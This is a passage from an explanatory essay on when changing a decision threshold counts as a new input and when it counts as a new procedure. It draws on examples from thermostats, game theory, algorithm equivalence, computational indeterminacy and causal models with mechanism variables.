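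She may never work out $C/L$. If she compares 30 with 20 on one evening and 30 with 40 on the other, the numbers 0.2 and 0.4 appear nowhere in her reasoning. They are an observer's summary of when she would switch. In that case, asking whether the threshold is an input or a parameter is slightly beside the point, because it follows from quantities that are inputs.

A second grower might reach a threshold of 0.4 differently. Her fuel still costs 20, but after a bad year she has decided to protect only when the expected loss is more than twice the cost, or $pL>2C$. The two growers now protect their trees on the same nights. The first still decides the same way but pays more for fuel, while the second has changed how she weighs money spent against fruit lost. We would therefore predict different thresholds if fuel cost 30, with the first grower's at 0.3 and the second's at 0.6.

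A defender of the one-procedure view could reply that the second grower also maximises expected utility, and that her utility function now counts money spent on protection double. This is consistent, but it comes close to treating her as a universal interpreter that runs any preferences loaded into it. We can't predict anything about an orchard from "maximise expected utility" until we know the utilities. The first grower's explanation has the advantage that we can check it by looking up the price of fuel.

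### Private costs as types

Game theorists routinely treat private costs as inputs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced the standard model, in which players don't know everything about one another's payoffs. In Harsanyi's main example, two firms compete on price, and each knows its own costs and finances but not its rival's. He rewrites a firm's payoff function so that everybody knows its mathematical form, but only certain players know some of the numbers in it. He collects everything private to a player, including her beliefs about the others, into a list $c_i$. Each possible value of the list is a *type*.

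A complete strategy then tells the player what to do for each type she might be. Suppose that a firm's cost per unit is either 20 or 40 and that its strategy $\sigma$ is

$$\sigma(20)=\text{low price},\qquad \sigma(40)=\text{high price}$$

The firm charges a low price if its cost is 20 and a high price if its cost is 40, but $\sigma$ is the same in either case. This has the same form as the curried thermostat.

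Harsanyi calls the private list the player's information vector because it contains what she knows and others don't, which suggests that it is something she reads. He also calls it her attribute vector because it describes her resources, her utility and her beliefs, which suggests that it is part of what she is. He describes its origin in two ways as well. In one, a chance event gives each firm its costs before play begins, so a firm that learns its costs are high would still be the same firm if they were low. In the other, chance picks the firms themselves from a population in which costs differ, so a firm with high costs is a different firm from one with low costs.

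Harsanyi credits Reinhard Selten with a version that has a separate player for every type. Two firms with two possible costs each become four players, and each player needs a plan only for its own cost. Harsanyi treats this version as equivalent to the original game, so game theory gives no reason to prefer one description to the other, at least for predicting how such a game will go.

The type can also represent much more than costs. If a player cannot use some strategy, Harsanyi keeps it among her options but gives it a payoff so low that she never chooses it. A firm that loses its only factory could then still produce, but at a ruinous loss. Throughout, the model assumes that each player assigns probabilities to whatever she doesn't know and maximises her expected payoff. If that is all we mean by a decision procedure, then no change in cost, belief or ability changes it. But the modeller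 must still list the possible types, and how likely they are, before seeing what the players do.

### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Stigler and Becker (1977) took this approach close to its limit in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, so when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

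Alfred Marshall, an earlier economist, had written that the more good music a person hears, the stronger her taste for it is likely to become. On Stigler and Becker's account, her taste stays the same and listening makes her better at it. They treat appreciation as something she produces from her own time and a stock of skill that grows with exposure. It has no market price, but it has a *shadow price*, the cost to her of producing one more unit:

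$$\pi=\frac{w}{MP}-A$$

Here $w$ is her hourly wage, $MP$ is the extra appreciation she gets from another hour, and $A$ is the value of the time she will save later by building skill now.

Suppose that her time is worth 10 an hour and a unit of appreciation is worth 6 to her. As a novice she gets 1 unit from an hour, and the future saving is worth 2, so a unit costs her $10/1-2=8$ and she stays at home. Years later she gets 2 units from an hour, and the future saving is down to 1 because she has fewer years left to benefit from it. A unit now costs her $10/2-1=4$, so she goes to the concert. In the model her threshold has stayed at 6 and the price has fallen below it, though her friends would say that it used to take more to get her to a concert, as if her threshold had dropped.

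They explain heroin the same way, except that past use makes euphoria more expensive to produce, so the user gets less of it. If her demand for euphoria is insensitive to its price, she still takes more heroin to produce that smaller amount. Many people would describe addiction as a clear case of a changed way of deciding, and describing it as a rise in the price of euphoria seems forced.

Stigler and Becker defend this as the more useful approach. Tastes have "endless degrees of freedom", so a change in taste can account for anything. Price explanations are more constrained, since theory requires that people generally buy less of a thing when its price rises. Their model also yields predictions, for example that a tax will reduce consumption less for harmful addictions than for beneficial ones like music. They concede that their thesis can't be proved directly and that it is in one sense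 trivial, because it only amounts to applying standard economic logic as widely as possible. They write that economists should choose between fixed and changing tastes according to which assumption gives more useful results.

That is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but it doesn't show that a given concertgoer's tastes have stayed the same. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes tastes as intractable but indispensable, because together with expectations they determine what people choose. Economists therefore have a reason to want to replace tastes with something easier to measure, though a stock of musical skill may not be.

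### Can we always invent a hidden input?

If someone changes her behaviour while everything we can see stays the same, we can always suppose that she is responding to some quantity we can't see. Perhaps the fruit grower had a private worry, or the music lover had acquired skill. We could attribute any apparent change in procedure to a hidden input in this way.

The mathematics supports the objection. Jiang describes a known construction that turns any random process into a deterministic one with an extra input. Suppose that a state $s$ and an action $a$ lead to the next state $s'$ by chance. Then there is a function $T$ such that

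$$s'=T(s,a,\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ is a random number, and we can imagine drawing every $\sigma$ before the process begins. A heater that switches on at random would become a perfectly regular device that consults a list. But no realistic agent can see the list, so a learning method that assumes a deterministic world ends up competing with an imaginary player who knows every outcome in advance.

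The best reply to the objection is that an input must be measured independently of the behaviour it explains. When the bank clerk turns away an applicant, a memo dated Monday that raises the minimum score is independent evidence, because we could have read it before the applicant walked in and predicted the refusal. A strict mood doesn't explain the refusal if the refusal is our only evidence for the mood. It would become a serious candidate explanation if we could detect it some other way, perhaps from how much the clerk had slept.

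We can partly check claims about musical skill, because Stigler and Becker make it depend on past listening and education, and we can ask people about both. But for Marshall, taste also changes with past listening, so evidence that someone has listened to a lot of music doesn't favour either account.

Powers's reference signals seem independent enough of the behaviour they explain, although he accepts that we observe them in organisms only indirectly, through the states that the organism maintains. If a compass stays at five degrees east and we conclude that the helmsman is aiming for that heading, we have only redescribed the compass reading. But we can then use the target we inferred to predict new behaviour, namely that when the wind shifts, he will move the wheel to bring the compass back to five degrees east.

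Measuring a proposed input independently is not quite enough. Suppose we record the time of every decision to the millisecond and propose that the clerk's rule depends on the time. The time is independent of her behaviour, and because no time recurs, some function of it fits her record perfectly. A proof in Jiang's paper shows how hard it is to detect a rule when cases don't recur. A learner sees a finite list of cases, each with a description and a yes-or-no outcome. Either the outcomes are coin tosses, or a fixed rule, itself picked at random, assigns an outcome to each description. When there are so many possible descriptions that almost certainly none repeats, no method of analysis can tell which it is appreciably better than by guessing. A learner who can bring back the same description several times can find out easily, since a fixed rule gives the same outcome every time. So a proposed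 input should take values that recur, or at least have a stated effect at values nobody has tried.

An unmeasured input may still exist. The minimum had already gone up before anyone found the bank's memo. When the record contains no independent trace of an input, we should usually conclude that we don't know what changed. The claim that the clerk has adopted a new procedure also needs evidence, because we could keep inventing new procedures as easily as hidden inputs. For a machine, the evidence might be a technician's invoice or a new software version.

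### Three practical criteria

People distinguish inputs from parameters by asking how often a value changes, who writes it, or whether the system reads it when it decides. These tests usually give the same answer for a thermostat's dial but can give different answers for other things.

How often the value changes is the easiest sign to check but the least reliable. A wine cellar may stay at 12 degrees for a decade, but the temperature is still an input that its thermostat reads throughout. Conversely, a programmer who rewrites a rule every hour is producing a series of rules, rather than changing the input to one rule. If the value rarely changes, though, treating it as fixed will do little harm over a short period.

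Engineers conventionally distinguish set-points from gains by who chooses the value: users choose set-points, and engineers choose gains. This criterion doesn't separate the two when the same person chooses both, or when the machine does. Some aircraft autopilots adjust their own gains as airspeed changes, which makes a gain look much more like an input. The criterion also depends on where we draw the boundary, since "somebody outside" refers to a different group of people in each row of the thermostat's table. It is most useful for deciding whom to hold responsible for a change.

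The best guide to what a system will do next is whether it reads the value when it decides. Suppose that in January, when protection costs 20, the fruit grower works out her threshold of 0.2, writes it on a card and throws away the calculation. In March the cost rises to 40. The forecast is 0.3, which is above the number on the card, so she protects her trees, paying 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30. The cost of fuel was an input in January, but in March she uses only the forecast and the card. If a neighbour changed the 0.2 to 0.4, she would leave the trees unprotected.

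A computer fetches every stored number from memory, including the 20 in a thermostat whose set-point nobody can change, so in a trivial sense it "reads" them all. In a more useful sense, a device reads a value if the value could have been different tonight without anybody rebuilding the device, and the action would then have been different too. Checking this properly takes a causal test.

The bank's minimum score shows how the criteria can conflict. It changes perhaps twice a year, which makes it look like a parameter, but the clerk looks it up for every applicant, so a new minimum applies to the next person in the queue. For predicting her decisions, it is therefore an input. If she instead looks it up only once, when she arrives each morning, a new minimum announced at noon has no effect until the next day. The minimum is then a parameter of her decisions during a single afternoon, but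 an input to how she works over a week.

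## Choosing what makes two procedures the same

Suppose one thermostat heats below 20 degrees and another below 22, and an investigator has read both programs and knows exactly where each gets its threshold. She still can't say whether they follow the same procedure until she decides what "the same" requires. People use several standards, and these give different answers.

### Five standards, from strict to loose

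Some of the standards depend on where the number is stored, so the pair needs two versions. In the built-in version, one program contains the line "heat if the reading is below 20" and the other contains "heat if the reading is below 22". In the memory version, both programs contain the line "heat if the reading is below the stored number", but one device's memory holds 20 and the other's holds 22.

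The strictest standard is *same program text*. Under it, the built-in programs are different procedures because they differ by one character, while the memory programs are the same procedure because their text is identical. An inspector needs this standard to check that nobody has altered an approved program. A program that cooperates in a game only with exact copies of itself also uses it. The standard is too strict for most other purposes, because even adding a comment would make a program count as a different procedure.

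*Same algorithm* requires the same steps, however they are written. Running time, battery use and likely faults all depend on the steps. A thermostat that looks up each reading in a table can heat at the same temperatures as one that compares the reading with 20. But if one table entry is corrupted, the heater may stay off at 17.3 degrees and work normally at every other temperature. Whether the built-in thermostats share an algorithm is less clear. Many programmers would probably say they do, since each compares a reading with a constant. But on a common technical definition, two programs for the same algorithm must compute the same function, and these don't.

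*Same input-output function* requires only the same output for every input. A repairer replacing one thermostat with another can use this standard and ignore what happens inside. The built-in thermostats fail it because their outputs differ from 20 degrees up to 22. The memory versions pass if the stored number counts as an input, since both then compute $F$. If temperature is the only input, they fail, since one computes $f_{20}$ and the other $f_{22}$.

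Under the *same family of rules* standard, two procedures are the same if their rules differ only in the value of a stated parameter. All four thermostats meet this standard because each heats below some number, but a device that heats only above 22 would not. The standard suits someone writing a manual, because one explanation covers every setting.

*Same objective* is the loosest criterion, because devices with very different rules can serve the same purpose. A radiator valve that opens gradually as the room cools has no switching threshold, but it may keep a room just as comfortable as a thermostat does. Buyers compare heating systems in this way. Whether the two thermostats count as following the same procedure depends on how we word the objective. They can share the objective of keeping the occupants comfortable, which might require 20 degrees in one house and 22 in another, but they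 have different objectives if we specify the temperature.

| Standard | 20 and 22 in the program | 20 and 22 in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Same program text | different | same |
| Same algorithm | different if an algorithm must compute a single function, otherwise arguably the same | same |
| Same input-output function | different | same if the stored number is an input, different if only temperature is |
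| Same family of rules | same | same |
| Same objective | same for "keep the occupants comfortable", different for "keep the room at the stated temperature" | same for "keep the occupants comfortable", different for "keep the room at the stated temperature" |

The memory versions are an exception to the order from strict to loose, because they have the same text but compute different functions of temperature. Identical text guarantees identical outputs only if we count the contents of memory as part of the text or as an input.

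Moving the number from the program into memory can change the verdict on text without changing when either heater runs. It doesn't affect the family or the objective. So two people who disagree about whether turning up the thermostat changed its procedure or only an input may agree about the device but be using different rows of the table.

### Why "the same algorithm" is hard to define

"Same algorithm" is probably closest to what people mean by the same procedure, and it is the hardest of the five to make precise. The logician Richard Shore once listed some problems he called "probably pie-in-the-sky". One was to find an exact relation that holds between two programs when they express the same algorithm. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no such relation exists.

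The relation would have to be an *equivalence relation*. Every program must be equivalent to itself, and if A is equivalent to B, then B must be equivalent to A. It must also be *transitive*, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Such a relation sorts all programs into groups that don't overlap, and each group would be one algorithm.

Competent people disagree about when two procedures are the same. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while modern textbooks usually divide and keep the remainder. For 100 and 8, dividing gives remainders of 4 and then 0, so the answer is 4 after two divisions. Subtracting takes 13 steps, because it removes 8 from 100 twelve times and then 4 from 8 once. A child who cannot divide can use only subtraction. Most mathematicians still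 call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

One person can also give different answers for different purposes. Blass and colleagues describe two ways of feeding the output of one program into another. The faster way stores the whole intermediate result. The other uses little memory because it recomputes each character of that result whenever the second program needs it. A programmer with a tight limit on time or memory should treat these as two algorithms, but the difference may not matter to somebody with a fast computer and plenty of memory. Even renaming a variable can matter, because a new name as long as *War and Peace* may crash the software that translates the program.

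Even one person with one purpose can make judgments of sameness that fail to be transitive. *Quicksort* sorts a list by splitting it into smaller and larger items, then splitting each part again, and so on. *Insertion sort* takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place. Practical versions of quicksort stop splitting once a part has $M$ or fewer items and leave the rest to insertion sort. Raising $M$ by one looks like a minor adjustment. But on a list of 1,000 items, a program with $M=1$ sorts entirely by splitting, while one with $M=1000$ never splits the list and is just insertion sort. A reasonable person could say that any two programs whose $M$ differs by one are the same algorithm, yet still say that the programs with $M=1$ and $M=1000$ are different algorithms.

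The cutoff $M$ is a decision threshold, so the example also applies to thermostats. Suppose somebody raises a set-point from 20 to 22 degrees in 200 steps of 0.01 degrees. It would seem pedantic to say that the thermostat had a new procedure at 20.01. If no single step changes the procedure and sameness is transitive, the thermostat has the same procedure at 20 and 22, and with more steps the same is true of 5 and 40. If the procedures at 20 and 22 are different, at least one step must have changed the procedure, and there is no good reason to choose any particular one.

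Two of the five standards avoid this problem. If the procedure is the input-output function and the sensor is perfect, every step produces a new procedure. A real sensor might report temperatures only in tenths of a degree, and then only 20 of the 200 steps change what the heater does at any reading. For example, moving from 20.00 to 20.01 makes the heater run at a reading of 20.0, but the next nine steps change nothing. If the procedure is the family of rules, no step changes it. The family even includes a set-point of −50, at which the heater in an ordinary house would never run.

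The problem remains for anyone who wants small adjustments to preserve a procedure and large ones to change it. We could round every set-point to the nearest degree, but then 20.49 and 20.51 would give different procedures while 20.51 and 21.49 would give the same one. Blass and colleagues mention an alternative set theory in which a relation can be transitive over any feasible number of steps without being transitive over all of them, but someone would still have to decide whether 200 steps is feasible.

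They limit their argument to programs that finish a calculation without further contact with the outside world, and they expect other programs to be harder still. A thermostat is one of the harder cases because it keeps taking new readings.

### Grouping programs anyway

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, accepts much of this but still defines an algorithm as a group of equivalent programs. He follows Gottlob Frege's definition of a number, in which 42 is the collection of all sets with 42 members. Similarly, mergesort is the collection of all programs that implement mergesort. Two programs belong to the same algorithm if they are "essentially" the same, for instance if they perform two unrelated tasks in opposite orders, or if one runs a loop $n$ times and the other runs it $n-1$ times and then does the last round separately.

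Yanofsky's grouping falls between two extremes, one in which every program is its own algorithm and one in which all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm. He admits that the choice of a grouping between them is subjective and may depend on the purpose, which is why his title begins with "Towards". *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) repeats the definition and adds that each way of deciding which programs are essentially the same produces a different system of algorithms.

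Under this definition, the built-in thermostats always have different algorithms, because equivalent programs must compute the same function. In Yanofsky's simple programming language, a program builds the number 20 by starting from zero and adding one twenty times, so changing the set-point to 22 adds two more operations. None of his rules for rewriting programs can remove them.

Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, reply to Blass and colleagues more directly. They argue that disagreement is a weak objection, because people are bound to disagree about a notion nobody has yet defined. They also think programs can express the same algorithm to different degrees, so an imperfect equivalence relation may still be useful. They look for such a relation among very simple programs that only read and set individual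 bits and jump forwards.

Bergstra and Middelburg count two such programs as the same if they behave identically when they run. They also allow a programmer to renumber the places where a program keeps its intermediate results, swap 0 and 1 consistently in one of those places, or exchange two neighbouring instructions whose order never matters. They are unsure whether to allow deleting an instruction that has no effect on the result. Their reply works well against the argument from disagreement, but less well against the quicksort example, which needs only one person and one purpose.

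Another possibility is to let the groups overlap. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, observes that every program for the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm is also a program for the division version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is false, because a program can find remainders in other ways. One program can therefore implement several algorithms, some more specific than others.

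This fits the built-in thermostats rather well. Both implement "compare the reading with a fixed number and heat if it is lower", but one also implements the more specific "heat below 20" and the other "heat below 22". Whether they have the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of detail at which we describe them.

### Measuring a distance between programs

We could also replace the yes-or-no question with a question of degree. Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines a distance between programs. He starts with transformations that never change what a program computes, whichever program they receive. Adding a comment is an example. To get from program $i$ to program $j$, we apply a chain of such transformations $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and the cost of the chain is the complexity of its most complex step. The distance is the cost of the cheapest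 chain:

$$d(i,j)=\min_{\text{chains from } i \text{ to } j}\;\max_m K(s_m)$$

Here $K(s_m)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the code for $s_m$.

An allowed transformation must preserve the function of every program it is applied to. This rules out a trivial way to connect any two programs for the same function, which is to copy the second program into a comment in the first, one character at a time, and then flip a switch that runs the comment and disables the original code. Flipping the switch would change the function of any program whose comment did something else. A transformation that flipped the switch only when this was safe would need information about which programs compute the same function. No algorithm can work that out in general, so the transformation has to contain this information, which can make it very complex.

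Because only the most complex step counts, a long chain costs no more than its worst step:

$$d(i,k)\leq\max\big(d(i,j),\,d(j,k)\big)$$

In the quicksort example, a single transformation can recognise one particular quicksort program and raise its cutoff by one. Applying it 999 times counts no more than applying it once, so it places the same upper limit on the distance between cutoffs of 1 and 1,000 as between cutoffs of 1 and 2. Because small changes don't add up, the distance doesn't show quicksort gradually turning into insertion sort.

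Doubrovinski also defines the distance only between programs that compute the same function, so it doesn't apply to $f_{20}$ and $f_{22}$. It can compare two ways of building a 20-degree thermostat, such as a direct comparison with 20 and a two-argument program that always receives 20. Even there it would be little use to an engineer, because Doubrovinski proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no program can estimate the distance even roughly, even with access to an oracle that identifies which programs eventually stop.

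A cruder distance, the number of inputs on which two procedures give different outputs, works better for thermostats. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that no general method can tell whether two programs give the same outputs on infinitely many inputs, but for a finite set we can run both on every input and compare. A sensor that covers 5 to 35 degrees in tenths has 301 possible readings. The 20-degree and 22-degree thermostats differ on 20 of them, from 20.0 to 21.9, while thermostats whose set-points are 0.01 degrees apart differ on at most one. Small changes do add up on this measure, so we don't have to find the step at which the procedure changed.

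The count doesn't distinguish a table of readings from a comparison with 20, although they can fail in different ways. It also gives every reading equal weight, so the two thermostats count as different even in a house that never gets warmer than 15 degrees. Someone who needs a yes or no, perhaps because a contract forbids changing the procedure, still has to decide how much disagreement makes two procedures different.

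### A gate with three levels

Every standard except program text assumes that we know what a device's states stand for. Philosophers of computing have found cases in which this is unclear because one physical process fits several mathematical functions equally well. They call this *computational indeterminacy*. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true", the gate computes AND. If high means "false", its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes OR.

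In that case, the two readers give the same voltages opposite labels. In another example, which comes from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, they draw a threshold in different places. The gate has three levels, low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4) and high (5–6). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Everyone agrees that low stands for 0 and high for 1, but medium can go with either:

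| Inputs | Output | Medium read as 0 | Medium read as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both low | low | 0 | 0 |
| one low, one high | medium | 0 | 1 |
| at least one medium | medium | 0 | 1 |
| both high | high | 1 | 1 |

Reading medium as 0 gives AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Reading it as 1 gives OR, because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Switching from the first reading to the second lowers the line between 0 and 1 from about 4.5 volts to about 2.5. Lowering a threshold also turned McCulloch and Pitts's neuron from AND to OR, but that threshold was part of the neuron. Here the interpreter sets the threshold, and the gate stays the same.

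Suppose a heater runs at full power below 20 degrees, at half power from 20 to 22, and not at all above 22. Someone who counts half power as "on" will report a threshold of 22, and someone who counts only full power will report 20. Someone comparing the two reports might conclude that the heater's rule had changed, although nobody had touched the heater.

### What fixes the computation?

On Shagrir's own semantic view, what a device computes depends partly on what its states represent. Suppose the gate controls a robotic arm that moves further at higher voltages. If the medium output represents an instruction to move, the gate computes OR, and if it represents an instruction to stay still, the gate computes AND. This gives a definite answer once we know what the medium output represents, but something has to determine that too. If an observer decides what it represents, the observer is still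 choosing the threshold. The view also risks circularity for anyone who hopes to explain how brain states represent things by describing what the brain computes.

*Mechanistic* accounts try to define computations without referring to representation. On Joe Dewhurst's version, as Fresco describes it, a computation depends only on physical properties. The gate responds to certain voltages in certain ways, and describing its computation doesn't require choosing between AND and OR. Fresco objects that this makes computations far too specific. Two AND gates of the same design in the same phone have slightly different voltage ranges, so they would perform different computations. A gate that works by water pressure could never compute the same thing as an electronic one.

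Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this by grouping together all the inputs that a device treats alike. Two gates with different voltage ranges can then perform the same computation, and so can the water gate. The three-level gate treats three groups of voltages differently, so it seems to compute a function with three values, which is neither AND nor OR. Fresco thinks this is a problem because we identify the groups by first observing the pattern we wanted to explain. He also worries that the grouping separates what a system computes from what scientists use to explain its behaviour. Researchers explain how a locust escapes an approaching object partly by saying that one of its neurons multiplies. For Coelho Mollo, multiplication is a further description of the neuron and doesn't determine which computation it performs. Devices also don't always use every distinction they can make. For example,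 a three-level gate might only ever be used in a machine that needs two levels.

In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo adds that a device computes only if computing is one of its functions, in the sense in which pumping blood is a function of the heart. A device can therefore compute incorrectly, as a word processor does if it displays "s" when somebody presses "a".

The distinction helps with a worn thermostat whose dial is set to 20 but whose weak spring makes the heater come on below 22. If the computation is whatever the device physically does, the wear has changed it. If it is what the device is supposed to do, the thermostat is still computing "heat below 20", with some errors. Coelho Mollo concedes that his account is vulnerable because it needs an objective theory of what things are for. A thermostat's purpose can come from its designer's intentions, but an animal's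 cannot, because it has no designer.

Some philosophers accept that the answer depends on the observer's perspective. Coelho Mollo objects that if a perspective rests only on somebody's interests, almost anything can count as computing, since he could treat his lamp as computing a function just to illustrate a point. The shared theories and methods of a scientific community are a stricter guide, but he still considers them a worse basis for computation than functions that a system has independently of any observer.

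Fresco argues that things in the world beyond a system's sensors and muscles can count as the inputs and outputs of its computation. Suppose the robotic arm's job is to ring a bell that it reaches only at the high setting. Low and medium both leave the bell silent, so the gate computes AND. If the arm's job is instead to scare birds, and any movement will do, the gate computes OR. Fresco denies that his view amounts to the semantic view, but it does imply that moving the arm from the bell to an orchard to scare birds changes what the gate computes, even though nobody has altered the gate.

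We may not need to look as far as the orchard to tell whether the gate acts as AND or OR. If its output feeds a switch that closes at 4.5 volts, the gate acts as AND for the rest of the machine. If the switch closes at 2.5 volts, the gate acts as OR, and an engineer could connect both switches at once. In such a machine, the interpreter is a component whose threshold she can measure. The same approach works for the heater with three power levels. If a fan starts whenever the heater draws any power, the relevant threshold is 22 degrees, and if the fan starts only at full power, it is 20.

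## Testing the change with a causal model

An engineer who opens a machine can measure where each component switches. If somebody later moves a threshold, she can't tell from those measurements whether the component has a new input or a new rule. Drawing a causal model helps because she has to state which quantities can vary and which relationships between them stay the same. She can then change one thing at a time and compare the results with the model.

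### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables with an equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes, which may be other variables on the list or random influences from outside it. For the thermostat at a single moment, the list might contain the room temperature $x$, the dial setting $s$ and the state of the heater $h$. The heater's equation is

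$$h=F(x,s)$$

and a diagram of the model has arrows from $x$ and $s$ to $h$. The weather and the owner affect $x$ and $s$ from outside the list.

To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation and leave the others unchanged. A *hard* intervention replaces the equation with a constant. Turning the dial to 22 is a hard intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(s=22)$. A *soft* intervention replaces the equation with a different function, such as when the setting is controlled by a clock that lowers it at night instead of by the owner.

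We learn different things from intervening and from watching. If the dial is at 20 and we see the heater running, we can infer that the room is below 20 degrees. If we bypass the relay and switch the heater on ourselves, it runs at any temperature, so we can infer nothing about the room's temperature.

### Adding the mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues extend these models with an idea from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). They call the ordinary variables, which take a value on each occasion, *object-level variables*. Each has exactly one *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on its causes. For example, the heater's state $h$ is either on or off, while the value of its mechanism variable $\tilde h$ is a function, such as $F$.

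We can intervene on either kind of variable. If we switch the heater on by hand tonight, we change $h$ but not $\tilde h$, and tomorrow the thermostat works as before. Rewiring the relay so that the heater runs when the room is warmer than the setting changes $\tilde h$.

The mouse that looks for cheese on an icy floor has three object-level variables:

| Object-level variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
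| The mouse's choice, left or right | The mouse's decision rule |
| The square where it ends up | The ice, on which it goes the way it chose with probability $p=0.75$ |
| Whether it gets the cheese | The odds that the cheese is on the right, $q=0.9$ |

Picking the mouse up and putting it on the right-hand square intervenes on its position, and the mouse then gets the cheese with probability 0.9. Scattering sand on the ice intervenes on a mechanism, because it raises $p$.

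The mouse's best choice depends on both $p$ and $q$. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, and if it goes left, with probability $(1-p)q+p(1-q)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives right's advantage over left:

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

With the original numbers this is $0.5\times 0.8=0.4$, the difference between 0.70 and 0.30. If an experimenter lowers $q$ to 0.1, it becomes $0.5\times(-0.8)=-0.4$, so a mouse that knows about the change switches its rule to "go left". Intervening on the cheese's mechanism has changed the mouse's mechanism, so the diagram needs an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. It also needs an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the mouse's, because if $p$ falls to 0.25 while $q$ stays at 0.9, the mouse does best to aim left, since it will usually slip right.

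If the experimenter lowers $q$ only to 0.6, though, the mouse's rule stays the same, because going right still works with probability 0.55 and going left with 0.45. As long as $p$ is above 0.5, the best rule switches when $q$ crosses 0.5. An experimenter who tried only 0.9 and 0.6 would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the odds. Kenton and colleagues vary one variable while holding every other fixed, and draw an arrow if any two of its values make a difference. For anything with a threshold, the tested values have to include some on each side of it.

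Causal models rarely include arrows between mechanisms, because people commonly assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The standard example is the effect of altitude on air temperature. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law that makes high ground colder is the same everywhere. Decision rules often break this assumption, because a well-informed agent chooses its rule based on how the other mechanisms work.

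A diagram without mechanisms can therefore leave out what would make an agent change its threshold. Suppose two fruit growers each protect their trees when the forecast probability of frost is above a number written on a card. One rewrites her card whenever the price of fuel changes, and the other never does. Without mechanisms, both growers have the same diagram for any given night, with one arrow from forecast to decision. When mechanisms are included, only the first grower's diagram has an arrow from the mechanism that sets fuel prices to her decision rule.

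Kenton and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in an earlier diagram of a content recommender, a program that chooses what to show people online. The program aims for clicks predicted by a model of the user, not actual clicks. The diagram seemed to show that the program had no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the predictions, which in turn change the program's policy. The diagram fits both this arrangement and a safer one.

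### Changes the agent knows about

An agent can adapt its rule to a change only if it finds out about the change. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the agents know of it when they choose their policies and *post-policy* if they don't. They represent pre-policy interventions as changes to mechanisms and post-policy ones as changes to object-level variables. Moving the cheese for one trial without warning the mouse is post-policy, so the mouse still goes to the right.

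Their main example shows how much the difference can matter. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm can see only whether he went to university. A job is worth 5 to him. University costs him 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, the worker goes to university whether he is hard-working or lazy, and the firm hires only graduates.

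Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery, it knows that a degree no longer indicates temperament. It then gains 0.5 on average by hiring an applicant and loses 0.5 on average by rejecting one, so it hires everybody. The average worker gets $5-0.5\times 1.5=4.25$. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery and goes on hiring only graduates, half of the workers get 3.5 on average and the other half get nothing, so the average worker gets 1.75. The lottery is identical in both cases, but the firm changes its policy only in the first.

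Hammond and colleagues point out that whether an intervention is pre-policy or post-policy depends on the information agents have when they decide, even though the names suggest timing. A lottery that began years before the firm drew up its hiring policy is still post-policy if the firm never heard of it.

Their scheme treats each intervention as known either to every agent or to none. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) drops this restriction, so each agent can respond to the changes it knows about. Suppose the bank raises its minimum credit score from 600 to 650 and tells its clerk but not the public. The clerk turns away an applicant with a score of 620, who applied only because he thought the minimum was still 600. The change is pre-policy for the clerk but post-policy for the applicant, because only the clerk could take it into account when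 deciding what to do.

### The dial as a variable or as part of a mechanism

Kenton and colleagues ask how a thermostat would respond to a reversed heater, but they don't discuss turning its dial. Applying their kind of model to the dial gives one of two answers, depending on whether the dial is on the list of variables:

| What somebody does | Dial on the list | Dial left out |
|---|---|---|
| Warms the room with a gas stove | changes $x$ | changes $x$ |
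| Switches the heater on by hand | changes $h$ | changes $h$ |
| Turns the dial from 20 to 22 | changes $s$, while $\tilde h$ is still $F$ | changes $\tilde h$ from $f_{20}$ to $f_{22}$ |
| Rewires the relay to heat above the setting | changes $\tilde h$ | changes $\tilde h$ |

Turning the dial changes the heater's mechanism in a model that leaves the dial out, but not in a model that includes it as an object-level variable, where the heater still depends on temperature and the dial in the same way. The other three rows are the same in both models.

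The two models are consistent because $\tilde h$ stands for different things in them. In the longer model it is the heater's dependence on temperature and dial, and in the shorter one it is the dependence on temperature alone. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. Suppose people start measuring temperature on a new scale. In a model that includes the blueprint, the designer responds by drawing a different one, and the way a factory turns blueprints into thermometers stays the same. In a model without the blueprint, the new scale seems to act directly on the thermometers.

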